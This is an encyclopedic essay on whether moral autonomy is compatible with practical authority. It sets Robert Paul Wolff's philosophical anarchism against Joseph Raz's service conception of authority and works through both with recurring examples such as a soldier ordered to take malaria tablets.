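# Whether autonomy can survive deference to practical authority

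## Obeying, taking advice and deciding for oneself

Practical authority is the right to tell another person what to do and thereby give her a duty to do it. Governments claim it over citizens, officers over soldiers, parents over children, and employers over staff. It is hard to reconcile with another idea most people accept, that an adult is responsible for her own conduct and so has to work out for herself what she ought to do. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff gave the conflict its best-known modern statement in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), an extract from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*. He concluded that no state could have a right to its subjects' obedience, a view called philosophical anarchism. The view concerns duty rather than behaviour, so someone who holds it may still pay her taxes and stop at red lights.

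The most influential reply came from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who began developing it a few years after Wolff's book appeared. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he described the problem as whether anything could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

### A recommendation, an order and a robbery

Suppose Ruth is about to spend a year in a country where malaria is common, and a course of tablets would protect her. Her doctor might explain the infection rates and the side effects until Ruth sees for herself that she should take the tablets. She would then be persuaded by an argument. Wolff says that in such cases the speaker is merely the occasion for the listener to realize what she ought to do, and that a friend or her own conscience could have served as well.

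Most patients cannot follow the evidence that far. Ruth takes the tablets because she trusts the doctor who recommends them, which is taking advice. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, points out that this is already much like letting someone else decide. A patient who follows expert advice sets aside the reasons she knows of for not following it (she dislikes pills, a cousin had bad dreams on them) and leaves the weighing to the doctor. She may even have a duty to follow the advice, because she promised her insurer that she would or because she owes it to her family to stay well. But the doctor cannot create such a duty by announcing it. Owens calls talk of "doctor's orders" a "grumpy metaphor", and says a doctor can back up her advice with a real order only if she and the patient are both in the army.

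In a military version of the case, the doctor is Ruth's medical officer and orders her to take the tablets. Owens defines commanding someone as communicating the intention of putting her under an obligation by that very communication. If the officer has the authority she claims, the order gives Ruth a new duty when it reaches her.

A robber who tells Ruth at gunpoint to hand over the tablets may use the same grammar as the officer. He gives her a very good reason to comply by changing what will happen if she refuses, but he does not claim that she owes him anything. Wolff calls the robber's ability to compel compliance "power" and reserves "authority" for a right to command. He finds this distinction in ordinary speech, where people who dodge their taxes may admit to cheating the government, but nobody speaks of cheating a thief.

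*Reason-Giving and the Law* sorts the ways people give each other reasons along similar lines. They can point out facts that already count for or against an act, as the doctor does, or change the facts, as the robber does. They can also make requests and issue commands, whose open purpose is to give someone a reason. Requests can come very close to commands. If Tom asks his friend James to help him move house, James may have a duty to go. Owens still distinguishes the two, because Tom does not claim to bind James by his say-so, and James would see a blunt instruction from Tom as an insult and perhaps as grounds for refusing.

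Some would see less difference between the officer and the robber. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) argues that only directives backed by the threat of a sanction are authoritative, although he also requires a plausible claim of right, which the robber lacks. Owens grants that people entitled to command are often entitled to enforce their commands too, but he treats these as separate entitlements. A parent may have the right to tell a child to stay at home but no right to use force to keep her there. Wolff's problem arises on either account, because a penalty gives Ruth a prudential motive for taking the tablets but doesn't settle whether she has a duty to obey.

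### Duties that come from an order

A directive is an order, rule or ruling meant to bind the person it addresses. Its force does not depend on the merits of what it prescribes. If the medical officer had chosen a different drug, or Mondays instead of Fridays, Ruth would have had a duty to do that instead. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) reports that most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives provide them. Promises work similarly. A person can bind herself to be at the station at noon, or equally at one o'clock, by promising to be there. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour claims to bind other people in the same way, so that drivers who already had a duty to drive safely now have a duty to keep to that limit.

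The independence from content has limits. A manager may have authority over how her employees do their work but no authority to tell them to do something dangerous or immoral. Owens holds the person who receives an order responsible for checking that it comes from the right source, falls within the source's remit and demands nothing unconscionable. Within those limits, the recipient may still have a duty to do something unwise, since a duty that lapsed whenever Ruth disagreed with the officer would add nothing to her own opinion. Theorists disagree about how the duty bears on her other reasons. Some treat it as an especially weighty reason to be balanced against the others, while Raz thinks it excludes certain opposing reasons from consideration altogether.

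### Expertise, power and right

Ruth's civilian doctor has theoretical authority, which is expertise that gives others reason to believe what the expert says. Her diagnosis is a reason for Ruth to believe that she has a certain kind of fever. The medical officer's order is a reason for Ruth to do something, whatever she thinks of the order. One person may have both kinds of authority, but it is easy to have one without the other. A leading malaria specialist who meets Ruth on a train has no evident right to order her to take medicine. Armies suppose that a mediocre medical officer may have that right because of her post.

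The boundary between obeying and taking advice is a little unclear in practice. Owens notes that advice aims at action too, since a patient who is convinced by her doctor that she should go to hospital, but stays at home out of fear, has not taken the doctor's advice. A few philosophers go further and deny that practical authority makes sense. They regard governments, at best, as experts on what people's duties already are.

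"Authority" can also mean either having a right to command or seeming to have one. A ruler has de facto authority when people generally obey her because many of them believe that she has a right to command. She has legitimate authority when that belief is true. Wolff observes that the sight of a uniform is often enough to produce this belief. If an impostor in a medical officer's uniform hands out tablets and the whole unit obeys, he has de facto authority over the unit but no legitimate authority. He also differs from a robber, because he does not have to threaten anyone. Writers in the tradition of Max Weber often use "legitimate" for any regime whose subjects accept it, whereas Wolff and Raz argue about whether the subjects would be right to accept it.

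In this debate, obeying means doing what one is told because one is told to. Someone who does the same act for other reasons is only going along with the directive. Wolff illustrates the difference with a sinking ship. The captain is giving orders about the lifeboats, everyone else is following them, and a passenger decides to do as the captain says because confusion would lead to deaths. She is not acknowledging the captain's authority, since she would have done the same if another passenger had started shouting "orders" and people had followed them. In the same way, Ruth is not obeying the officer's order if she takes the tablets because she had already decided to, or because she wants to avoid a scene at breakfast.

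An onlooker could not tell whether someone was obeying or acting for another reason, and the state seldom cares so long as people comply. Owens thinks the difference matters because, on his view, obedience shifts responsibility to the person who gave the order. If an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car and the soldier obeys, the owner should complain to the officer. If the officer had only asked, the soldier would have to answer for it too. But Owens does not think that orders excuse an atrocity. Wolff thinks responsibility does not shift even in mild cases. He holds that a person who submits to another's will is still responsible for what she does and has simply stopped deliberating about it.

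### Reasons, and acting as they require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that actually favours an act, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge. That the local mosquitoes carry malaria is a normative reason for Ruth to take the tablets, even if she doesn't know that they carry it. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes to favour an act and acts on. If Ruth takes the tablets because she wrongly believes they will help her sleep, her motivating reason has nothing to do with malaria.

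A person conforms to reason when she does what her normative reasons support, whatever her motive. Ruth conforms when she swallows the tablets under the illusion about sleep, and she would also conform if she swallowed them purely because the officer told her to. How well a person conforms to reason is therefore separate from how much she decides for herself, and someone with poor judgement on a subject may conform better by doing what another person says. Raz's argument that obedience can serve a person's own reasons depends on it. Wolff can accept this possibility without changing his position, because he never claimed that people who decide for themselves decide well. In his view, a person can act wrongly and still be responsible, provided she fulfils her duty to try to find out what is right.

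### Two kinds of autonomy

Autonomy means self-government, but the word is used for two different ideals. One is moral autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, an idea that comes from Immanuel Kant. For Wolff, the morally autonomous person makes the final decision about what she ought to do, based on her own assessment. She may listen to advice, but she judges for herself whether it is good. Wolff thinks everyone who can choose and reason has an obligation to be autonomous in this sense.

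Personal autonomy is shaping one's own life through one's own choices, including those with no particular moral content, such as where to live or what work to do. *Moral Autonomy and Personal Autonomy* (2005) describes those who value it as offering an account of what a person's interest consists in, whereas moral autonomy concerns reconciling one person's ends with everyone else's. It also suggests that the two have more in common than modern writers like to admit, since both may require deliberation and self-control. Raz distinguished them more firmly, warning readers in a passage quoted in *Kant's Conception of Personal Autonomy* not to confuse personal autonomy with the "only very indirectly related" moral notion.

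An argument about one of these ideals can easily fail to address the other. Raz held that a person has personal autonomy when she has an adequate range of worthwhile options and the ability to choose among them. Owens asks why commands should pose any special threat to that, and imagines an order not to brush one's teeth more than twice a day. Such an order is objectionable but barely reduces a person's options. The order to take malaria tablets may even widen Ruth's options, because it keeps her well enough to use them. Wolff's complaint still applies, because if Ruth obeys either order, she lets someone else make the final decision about what she ought to do. It makes no difference to him how trivial the matter was or how much good came of it. Conversely, a prisoner may judge every moral question for herself and still have almost no say in the course of her life.

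A related confusion is over whether autonomy is a duty or a right. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* contrasts Wolff with later anarchists such as A. John Simmons, who start from a right to choose one's own life. If autonomy is such a right, an authority conflicts with it only by commanding something other than what the person would have chosen. For Wolff, the conflict arises as soon as she owes anyone obedience, even if every command matches her own judgement. He thinks she has a duty to decide, and that no one could have a right to her neglecting that duty.

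### Three sentences that cannot all be true

With these terms in place, the puzzle is short.

1. A responsible person acts on her own judgement of what she ought to do.
2. She must obey a legitimate authority even when she judges otherwise.
3. Some authorities are legitimate.

Each claim looks true, but they conflict if the medical officer's authority over Ruth is legitimate and Ruth, having read about the side effects, judges that she ought not to take the tablets. She must then take them because she is subject to a legitimate authority, and must not take them because she is a responsible person.

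Any two of the three sentences are consistent, so rejecting or revising any one of them can resolve the conflict. Robert Ladenson roughly rejects the second, that legitimate authority means a right to obedience. He described political authority as a justified practice of issuing and enforcing directives, which may leave subjects with no duty to comply. Few have followed him. Wolff keeps that sentence and the first, that people have a duty to act on their own judgement, but rejects the third and concludes that there are no legitimate authorities. Raz keeps the second and third and revises the first. He thinks that a responsible person may sometimes let another's judgement replace her own, and that doing so can be a way of meeting her responsibilities. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, reads Raz as answering Wolff on Wolff's own terms, since Raz does not dispute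 the moral standing Wolff gives autonomy.

Raz's reply opposes only the claim that no authority could be legitimate, which philosophers call a priori anarchism. Gur separates this from the more modest a posteriori claim that nobody has yet produced a convincing argument for a general duty to obey the law. Raz largely accepts this second claim. He could tell Ruth that she must take the officer's tablets and still doubt that she has a duty to obey every law of the country that sent her abroad.

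## Wolff's argument that an autonomous person never obeys

Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, reports that he became an anarchist by failing to prove the opposite. He had meant to justify the democratic state, and in his first year at Columbia University he promised a class on political philosophy that he would state the subject's fundamental problem and then solve it. Halfway through the semester he had to tell the students that he had no solution. He came to think that none existed, and the problem became an argument:

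1. Anyone who has free will and can reason has a duty to take responsibility for what she does.
2. Taking responsibility means making the final decision about what to do oneself.
3. Accepting someone's authority means doing what he says because he says it.
4. Someone who does this leaves the final decision to him.
5. So a person who accepts authority breaches her duty to take responsibility.
6. Nobody has authority over her unless she has a duty to obey him.
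7. So nobody has authority over her.

Wolff writes mainly about states, but none of these steps mentions one. If the argument works, it rules out the medical officer's authority over Ruth as much as a government's authority over its citizens. The anarchist's attitude to the law resembles a visitor's. On holiday in Britain, Wolff complies with British law out of prudence and because he values public order, without thinking he has any special duty to the British government. He thinks consistency requires him to take the same attitude to American law at home, and that his feeling of a closer bond with it is merely sentimental.

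The book sold more than a hundred thousand copies. By Wolff's account, the only philosopher who agreed with him was a graduate student in Australia. He said every reviewer thought the argument fatally flawed, but the reviewers disagreed about where the flaw was.

### Kant and the duty to decide

Wolff starts from Kant's premise that people are responsible for what they do because they can choose how to act. They can also reason about their choices, and Wolff thinks this gives them a duty to *take* responsibility by finding out the facts, examining their motives, predicting results and criticising their own principles. Young children have this duty only to the extent that they can reason, so the argument leaves room for a parent's authority over a toddler.

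When an adult works out what she ought to do, her conclusions take the form of instructions to herself. These are the laws that Kant's autonomous person gives herself. Someone who lets another person choose her principles abandons the freedom and reason that give her dignity. Wolff says Kant might have called this "the sin of willful heteronomy", where heteronomy means taking one's law from outside oneself.

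In his original preface, Wolff admits that he has "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory". He supplied part of it three years later in *The Autonomy of Reason*, a study of Kant, but it does not obviously help him. According to Ward, in *Never Trust a Wolff?*, Wolff keeps Kant's categorical imperative as a test that rules out principles nobody could consistently act on, but denies that it can supply any positive duties. He concludes that people have obligations to one another only where they have made an agreement, or would have if they had tried. But nobody has agreed to be autonomous, so it is hard to see where that duty comes from. Baugh (1984), in *Strange anarchy*, considers Wolff's concepts of autonomy and obligation incoherent. Wolff could answer that a person owes autonomy to herself and must have it before she can make agreements with anyone. This would make the theory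 consistent, but it wouldn't explain why the duty should override all others.

Patrick Riley objected that Kant believed citizens must obey the state and saw no conflict between this and their autonomy. Riley is right about Kant, but Wolff never claimed to follow Kant faithfully, and an idea can have consequences that its inventor would have rejected. The objection does mean that Wolff cannot rely on Kant's reputation to support the step from autonomy to anarchism.

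Richard Dagger's objection concerns what the duty requires. He treats autonomy as a capacity that people develop with help from others, so a state that educates and protects its citizens may leave them with more of it. Wolff is open to this objection because he at one point describes the duty as an obligation to achieve "the highest degree of autonomy possible". If obeying teachers for a few years would make Ruth a better judge of everything else for the rest of her life, a duty to achieve the most autonomy might require her to obey them. To avoid this conclusion, Wolff needs a duty never to hand over a decision, even when handing one over would protect many later ones, but he does not argue for such a duty.

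Wolff seems to have lost interest in arguing for this premise. In a new preface in 1998, he still called it "quite indisputable", but he ended by saying that he had spent most of his life looking for an a priori justification of the basic principles of morals and politics, and that the search was "ill-conceived". He did not explain why the duty to be autonomous should be an exception.

### The captain, the explorer and the doctor

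Wolff says that an autonomous person may do what someone tells her, but not because they told her to. The passenger in his sinking-ship example seems to break this rule, because she would have gone to a different lifeboat if the captain had sent everyone there. Harry Frankfurt accused Wolff of inconsistency. McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, defends him by pointing out that an order is an event like any other. A child's scream can give someone a reason to run and help, though the child has no authority over her. The passenger treats the captain's shouting the same way. She sees that other people are acting on it and works out what she had better do. On McMyler's reading, Wolff objects only to taking an order as a reason to stop working things out for oneself. This makes Wolff consistent, but it also makes his anarchism milder than it sounds, because an anarchist can do a great deal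 in response to other people's orders.

Wolff similarly distinguishes two ways of learning from others. A mathematician learns from a colleague by following a proof until he sees that it is valid, even if he could never have found it himself. People at home learn from an explorer by taking his word about places they can't see. Wolff says that a responsible person learns about her moral obligations only in the mathematician's way. He doesn't forbid taking someone's word about non-moral facts, so Ruth may accept on trust that there is malaria in the district, as long as she decides for herself what she ought to do about it.

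But Wolff's example of a doctor is harder to classify. Like Ruth's civilian doctor, this one only gives advice, yet Wolff says that by committing himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, he forfeits his autonomy in matters of health. He then says that forfeiting one's autonomy is obviously reasonable in some such situations, and even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is "ever reasonable not to do so".

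This is a surprising concession from someone who calls autonomy our primary obligation. If the duty is strict, a patient who trusts her doctor does wrong, even when trusting him is sensible. If the prospect of getting well can outweigh the duty, other benefits might too, such as keeping a whole unit free of malaria. The argument would then show only that there is a moral reason against obeying. Whether Ruth should obey would depend on how strong that reason was and what her obedience achieved.

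Wolff might reply that "reasonable" means prudent here, and that the prudent patient still neglects a moral duty. The text gives this little support, as he does not reproach the patient. In the 1998 preface, Wolff came closer to acknowledging the problem. He told readers that they could either be absolutists, who regard anything less than full autonomy as enslavement, or accept that autonomy comes in degrees and that more is better than less. He did not choose between these positions. His original conclusion needs the absolutist one, because if autonomy is a matter of degree, a state might take away a little and do enough good to justify the loss.

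### From a duty to refuse to the absence of a right

Even a strict duty to be autonomous might not establish anarchism. According to Beauchamp and Witkowski (1973), in *A Critique of Pure Anarchism*, Wolff holds both that a legitimate state has a right to command and its subjects a matching obligation to obey, and that autonomous people have an obligation to refuse to be ruled. They dispute that anarchism follows from these claims.

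One reason for doubt is that people sometimes have obligations they ought not to fulfil. Suppose James has promised to help Tom move house, and his daughter falls seriously ill that morning. He ought to stay with her, but he still owed Tom his help, which is why he should ring up and apologise. Likewise, it might be that Ruth ought to make her own decision about the tablets and that the officer still has a right to her obedience. She would then be justified in infringing that right. Wolff describes this kind of case when he calls the obligation to be autonomous "overriding", because overriding an obligation doesn't cancel it.

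Wolff could reasonably answer that nobody can acquire a duty to commit certain wrongs. A hired killer has no duty to his client to commit the murder, not even a weak one, and owes no apology if he doesn't do it. If leaving one's decisions to another person were always wrong in this way, no duty to obey could arise, and the officer would have no right for Ruth to infringe. It would also be odd to credit the officer with a right that nobody could respect without doing wrong. But this answer requires obedience to be wrong every time, which is hard to reconcile with Wolff's concession that patients may reasonably forfeit their autonomy to doctors.

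Ladenson avoids the problem by arguing that a justified state may enforce directives that nobody has a duty to obey. Jeffrey Reiman's reply to Wolff, *In Defense of Political Philosophy* (1972), also loosens the link between legitimacy and obedience. Ward reports that Reiman based political legitimacy on the belief that people are better off with a system of laws than without one. Wolff had anticipated this kind of reply in his opening chapter, where he agreed that defying even an unjust government can do more harm than good, but said that this does not settle whether the government has a right to command. He could accept Reiman's and Ladenson's use of the word "legitimate", since he denied only that Ruth has a duty to take the tablets because the officer said so, and neither account gives her that duty.

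### Unanimous direct democracy

Wolff allows one exception, a community in which everyone votes on every law and laws pass only unanimously. A member who obeys such a law is obeying herself, because she helped to make it and agreed to it. Wolff thinks this kind of self-legislation is the only possible source of legitimate authority. In his view, neither the wisdom of a command nor the expertise of the people who drafted it adds to its legitimacy.

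Wolff (2014), in *A Quick Reply to Arfamo*, recalls young men who opposed the Vietnam War but agonised over whether they had to obey the draft because America was a democracy. His argument implies that they did not have to. Under majority rule, someone who votes against conscription and loses has to serve because other people decided that he should. When elected representatives decide, he has even less say. Wolff agrees with Rousseau that being represented is little better than voluntary slavery.

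Defenders of majority rule often answer that the minority has agreed to it. Everyone might first promise to accept whatever the majority decides, so that later votes rest on a unanimous one. Wolff grants that such a promise would bind the people who made it. But he thinks they would give up their autonomy by making it, even if they made it freely, because they would then have to follow laws they had voted against and believed to be wrong. He holds that people can put themselves into servitude by their own choice.

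If the promise binds them, though, they have a duty to obey the majority, and the majority has a right to their obedience. That looks like a legitimate state, which Wolff elsewhere calls a logical impossibility. He can still say they should never have made the promise, but his conclusion would then be the weaker claim that nobody ought to create a legitimate state.

The exception also faces a problem. Suppose Ruth's community unanimously passes a law on Monday requiring everyone to take malaria tablets, and on Thursday Ruth reads something that changes her mind. If the law still binds her, she has to act against her judgement, like the outvoted conscript. If it no longer binds her, a law in this community binds people only while they agree with it, and nobody ever has to obey one. Wolff would do better to say that the law still binds her, because she made the decision herself on Monday. But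 then a person can be autonomous while acting against her present judgement, provided she settled the matter earlier.

By 1998 Wolff was describing unanimity as an "unattainable ideal", which he had included to show how far real states fall short. He also considered whether some states fall shorter than others. In South Africa's 1994 election, a party with 0.45 per cent of the national vote won two of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, whereas Americans who vote for a losing candidate in their district elect nobody. The South African system wasted fewer votes, but it left people without an identifiable local representative. Wolff concluded that we cannot measure which system comes closer to unanimous self-rule, and that the choice between them was a matter of ideology and group interest.

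### Promises

If acting against one's own judgement is a failure of responsibility, keeping a promise may be one too. James might agree to help Tom on Saturday, then feel that morning that his time would be better spent elsewhere. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century anarchist philosopher, accepted this consequence and rejected promises because they could prevent people from doing what was best when the time came. Carole Pateman suggested that Wolff should do the same, but he can hardly agree, because his own moral theory bases obligations between people on agreements.

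In a 1985 essay, Baugh argued that Wolff's theory gives people no reason to keep promises. He took Wolff to mean that an autonomous person pursues whatever goals she has as efficiently as possible, so she will drop a promise once it gets in the way. Ward thinks this overlooks Kant's consistency test, which Wolff kept. For example, a lecturer with nothing planned for Monday may spend it napping, but once he has agreed to meet his students that day, the plan to nap contradicts his own commitment and fails the test.

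A. John Simmons put the objection differently. A promise to help a friend gives the friend some authority to demand the help. Simmons asked why this promise is compatible with autonomy if a promise to obey the state is not.

Ward's answer borrows an idea from Reiman, who compared promising to obey with playing a wild card. Someone who promises to do whatever another person decides has bound herself to an act without knowing whether it will be good or wicked. Reiman thought such a promise was absurd and agreed with Wolff that it could not create an obligation. When Ruth promises to meet a friend for dinner, by contrast, she knows what she is promising and sets its limits herself. She has made a law for herself in something like Kant's sense, even if she would rather stay at home when the evening comes. A promise to obey the state covers laws the state has not made yet, and the state can change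 the terms at any time.

This rescues most everyday promises, but it does not rule out every promise to obey. Ward himself mentions people who promise to let a friend decide what they will do tomorrow evening, though everyone understands that this excludes robbing a bank. Beauchamp and Witkowski made a similar point about politics, where people usually consent to a government with limited powers. Ward replies that a state can redraw its own limits. That may be true, but the medical officer has to stay within army regulations that she did not write. If Ruth promised on enlisting to follow medical orders within those regulations, her promise is not a wild card, though it may still require her to swallow a tablet that she thinks she shouldn't take. Wolff would need some other reason to call this promise a breach of autonomy while accepting her promise to go to dinner.

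Ward also oversimplifies Wolff's position. On his reading, a promise to obey the state never creates an obligation. But when Wolff discusses majority rule, he treats the promise as binding and objects to what people give up by making it.

### Trusting what other people say

Most of what we know comes from other people, so if Wolff's argument forbade us to believe them, that would count heavily against it. McMyler argues that anarchism about practical authority and anarchism about theoretical authority are either both true or both false. Following the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, he starts with a version of Wolff's argument that does not depend on autonomy being a moral duty. An officer who gives Ruth an order means to give her a reason for acting that requires her to suspend her own judgement about what to do. The anarchist answers that a person who suspends her judgement is no longer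 responding to reasons. The anarchist concludes that there can be no reasons of this kind, and that taking oneself to have one is irrational rather than immoral.

Expert testimony appears to work in the same way. A climate scientist who tells McMyler that human activity is warming the planet expects him to believe it on her word rather than check a proof, even if his own experience suggests that temperatures are falling. If it makes no sense to suspend one's judgement about what to do, it should make no sense to suspend it about what is true. McMyler thinks most philosophers who study knowledge tacitly accept this, since they regard testimony as evidence that listeners weigh for themselves, as they would an instrument reading. Most political philosophers, however, reject anarchism about orders. McMyler argues that, without some relevant difference between belief and action, we should accept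 both kinds of anarchism or reject both, and he prefers to reject both.

One apparent difference between obeying an order and believing what someone says is that a soldier can obey an order she thinks is mistaken, but nobody can believe a statement while thinking it false. McMyler replies that the soldier has decided only to cease fire, not also to carry on, though she would not have ceased fire without the order. Similarly, someone may believe a friend's wildly improbable story, though she would not have believed it without the friend's word.

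The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out a more substantial difference. An official whose job is to choose which side of the road people drive on can make the right-hand side correct by saying so, whereas no expert can make a statement true by asserting it. McMyler accepts this but thinks it applies only to some directives. An arbitrator who orders a firm to pay for breaking a contract is supposed to find out whether the firm broke it, and her ruling cannot change whether it did. She is in much the same position as the scientist, who has to discover the facts before giving others a reason to believe them.

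McMyler's parallel may help Wolff. If testimony is evidence, a listener is still using her own judgement when she believes a scientist with a good record, so Wolff's premises do not forbid her belief. The same could be true of the patient who follows her doctor's prescription because she has reason to think the doctor competent. Wolff could then withdraw his claim that she forfeits her autonomy, and treat the duty to be autonomous as strict after all. He would also have to give up the contrast between the mathematician and the explorer, because people can judge how far to trust an explorer too.

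Wolff would still have to explain what he means by deciding for oneself. Anscombe noted that judging "for oneself" has two senses. In an undemanding sense, everyone who makes a judgement makes it for herself, and even the soldier who obeys the order to cease fire has made up her own mind to do so. In a more demanding sense, a person judges for herself only when she relies on grounds she can see. Anscombe thought it foolish to insist on this all the time, since someone may have good reason to think another person's moral advice more reliable than her own unaided conscience. Wolff's premise that a responsible person makes the final decision herself is very plausible in the undemanding sense, but then obedience doesn't violate it. In the demanding sense obedience does violate it, but so does taking a doctor's word about what to do, and few people would call a patient irresponsible for that.

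Suppose Ruth looks into the medical officer's record and finds that soldiers who follow the officer's orders fall ill much less often than those who decide for themselves. She concludes that she should take whatever the officer orders, without going over the evidence each time. Having judged the officer reliable, she no longer judges for herself whether to take the tablets. Wolff has to say that she has given up her autonomy, even though her own assessment supports the policy. Raz thinks that she may be doing what her reasons require.

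## Raz's argument that obedience can serve a person's own reasons

Raz set out the basic ideas of his theory in *The Authority of Law* (1979) and its main elements in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), then modified it in a 2006 article to answer some of the criticism. He called it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. People have reasons to act whether or not anyone tells them to, and Raz thinks an authority is legitimate when it helps them do what those reasons support.

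### The arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz starts with two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose Tom hires a builder to put up a garden wall for £6,000. The wall cracks within a month and Tom refuses to pay. He and the builder agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator, who hears them both and inspects the wall. She decides that the crack reduces its value by £1,500 and rules that Tom must pay £4,500.

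The arbitrator's ruling is itself a new reason for Tom to pay £4,500. Raz points out that she was supposed to base it on considerations that already applied to the two men, such as the price they had agreed and the state of the wall. She would have abused her position if she had favoured the builder because he was her cousin. Her ruling also replaces the original considerations. The crack used to be a good reason for Tom to withhold money, but he can no longer rely on it, even if he thinks the arbitrator underestimated the damage. Raz compares this to a court judgment, into which lawyers say the original claims merge.

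If the builder had instead asked Tom for £4,500 as a favour because he was short of money, Tom would have had one more thing to consider alongside the crack. Craig's *Raz and His Critics* (2009) opens with a passage in which Raz contrasts such requests with valid commands, which he calls "peremptory" reasons.

Raz says that the parties may ignore the arbitrator's ruling if she was drunk or had taken a bribe, or if important new evidence turns up. Tom also doesn't have to think she was right. He can tell his friends that the ruling was absurd, as long as he pays.

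Raz uses the example of Tom and the builder to show how a binding directive relates to the reasons behind it. He does not think that all authority depends on an agreement, although their agreement to arbitration might seem to explain why the ruling binds them. He gives separate conditions for when someone has authority.

### Reasons not to act on other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz had already developed the idea behind the arbitrator's ruling. Most reasons count for or against doing something, and people usually decide what to do by weighing them. Raz calls these first-order reasons. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

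Raz's example is Ann, who has had a long and upsetting day when a friend tells her about a complicated investment. The offer closes at midnight. Ann turns it down, explaining that she has no view on whether the investment is good. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she will not act on it. Her tiredness isn't a point against the investment, as a high fee would be. It wouldn't help for the friend to answer that the returns are excellent, because Ann can't assess that tonight. Raz concludes that when an exclusionary reason conflicts with a first-order reason it covers, the exclusionary reason prevails because of the kind of reason it is, however weighty the other is.

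On this account, a binding directive is both kinds of reason at once. The medical officer's order gives Ruth a reason to take the tablets and a reason not to act on her dislike of pills. Raz calls this combination a protected reason. Craig describes protected reasons as excluding some reasons from the subject's consideration, but Raz claims only that they exclude acting on those reasons. Ruth may still think about the side effects and conclude that the officer is wrong. In *The Authority of Law*, Raz says that someone under an authority can form her own view of the merits, but that it will make no practical difference as long as she follows the authority.

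Raz uses the distinction to answer Wolff in the same book. He accepts that a responsible person acts on her own judgement of what she ought to do, all things considered. He thinks Wolff mistakes this for a duty to act on her own judgement of the first-order reasons. Ann does not act on any judgement of the investment's merits, but she has hardly been irresponsible, because she based her decision on everything she knew, including her own unreliability.

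Wolff could point out that Ann sets aside one decision on one night, while a soldier may leave decisions to the officer for months. Ann also isn't following anyone else's decision. But the example shows that responsibility cannot always require acting on one's own view of the merits. Raz still has to explain when another person's order gives someone an exclusionary reason, since a stranger's order normally does not.

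### The dependence thesis

According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct and that bear on their actions in the circumstances the directive covers. The arbitrator satisfied it when she considered the contract and the crack. A legislature would violate it by raising a tax to enrich its own members, because the members' wish for money is not a reason that applies to the taxpayers.

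A directive can satisfy the thesis even if it is bad for everyone subject to it. For example, an officer may order soldiers to hold a bridge at great risk to their lives. If the soldiers have a duty to defend their country, that duty is among the reasons that apply to them, and the officer should take it into account along with their safety.

The thesis also allows authorities to use indirect methods. For example, a court may refuse to hear a type of evidence because judges have found that it misleads juries more often than it helps them. The evidence might have pointed to the truth in a particular trial, but the rule is still acceptable if courts that follow it come closer, overall, to what the parties' reasons support.

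Raz argues that an authority can change what people ought to do even if it only directs them to act on reasons they already have. He calls the opposing view the no-difference thesis. People may have a duty to contribute to hospitals and schools, for example, but this duty does not specify an amount. A tax law can set the amount, giving people a more definite duty that still depends on the reason they already had.

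### The normal justification condition

Even a conscientious authority may be bad at its job, so the dependence thesis does not settle who is entitled to give directives. Raz's main test is the normal justification condition, under which a person has authority over someone only if the subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so. She must have these reasons independently of the directives, or any order could pass the test by giving her a reason to obey it.

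As a simplified example, suppose Ruth will face a hundred decisions about her health while she is abroad. She would get 70 right on her own and 90 right if she tried to follow the medical officer's orders. The condition then holds, unless the officer's ten mistakes are much more serious than Ruth's thirty. If the officer's mistakes would kill her and her own would give her a mild headache, she would conform better to her reasons by deciding for herself.

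The condition concerns what happens when people *try* to follow directives. An officer who knew more about malaria than anyone else would still fail it if nobody could read her prescriptions, because soldiers who tried to follow them would take the wrong dose.

Raz's examples include laws on the safety of medicines. A pharmacy customer cannot test whether a tablet contains the right ingredients or find out for herself that it damages the liver of one patient in ten thousand. A competent regulator can, and because of this greater knowledge, people who take only the medicines it allows will be safer than people who rely on their own opinions.

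Raz also uses the example of traffic rules, which mainly help people coordinate. Like Anscombe's official, a legislature that tells everyone to keep left makes left the correct side. Its law helps drivers do what they all already had reason to do, which is avoid crashing into one another. The most experienced driver benefits as much as a learner does.

An authority needs some actual power to coordinate people, because it can do so only if enough of them follow it. Legitimate authority does not always require such power. In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish version of his 2006 article, Raz gives the Polish government in exile in London in 1940 as an arguable example of a legitimate government with no power over the population at home. Without that power, it could hardly have coordinated people there, for example by organising traffic in Warsaw.

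Wolff might say that drivers need only go along with traffic rules. Once everyone else keeps left, a sensible driver does the same, like the passenger in Wolff's sinking-ship example. This explains why people keep to one side of the road, where it is obvious what others are doing, but it is less convincing when a driver has to guess. A driver who stops at a red light only after working out whether anyone is relying on her to stop will occasionally guess wrong, a mistake she would avoid by stopping because the light is red. Whether the normal justification condition supports obedience therefore depends partly on how well people can judge such situations for themselves.

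Authorities can also save people the trouble of deciding. Ruth might choose a malaria drug as well as the officer does if she spent three weeks reading the trials. Raz says in *The Morality of Freedom* that following an authority can spare people the time, money and anxiety that decisions involve. This benefit counts even if the officer is no better than Ruth at choosing drugs. If the officer were slightly worse, Ruth might still do better to defer to her and spend the three weeks on something more important.

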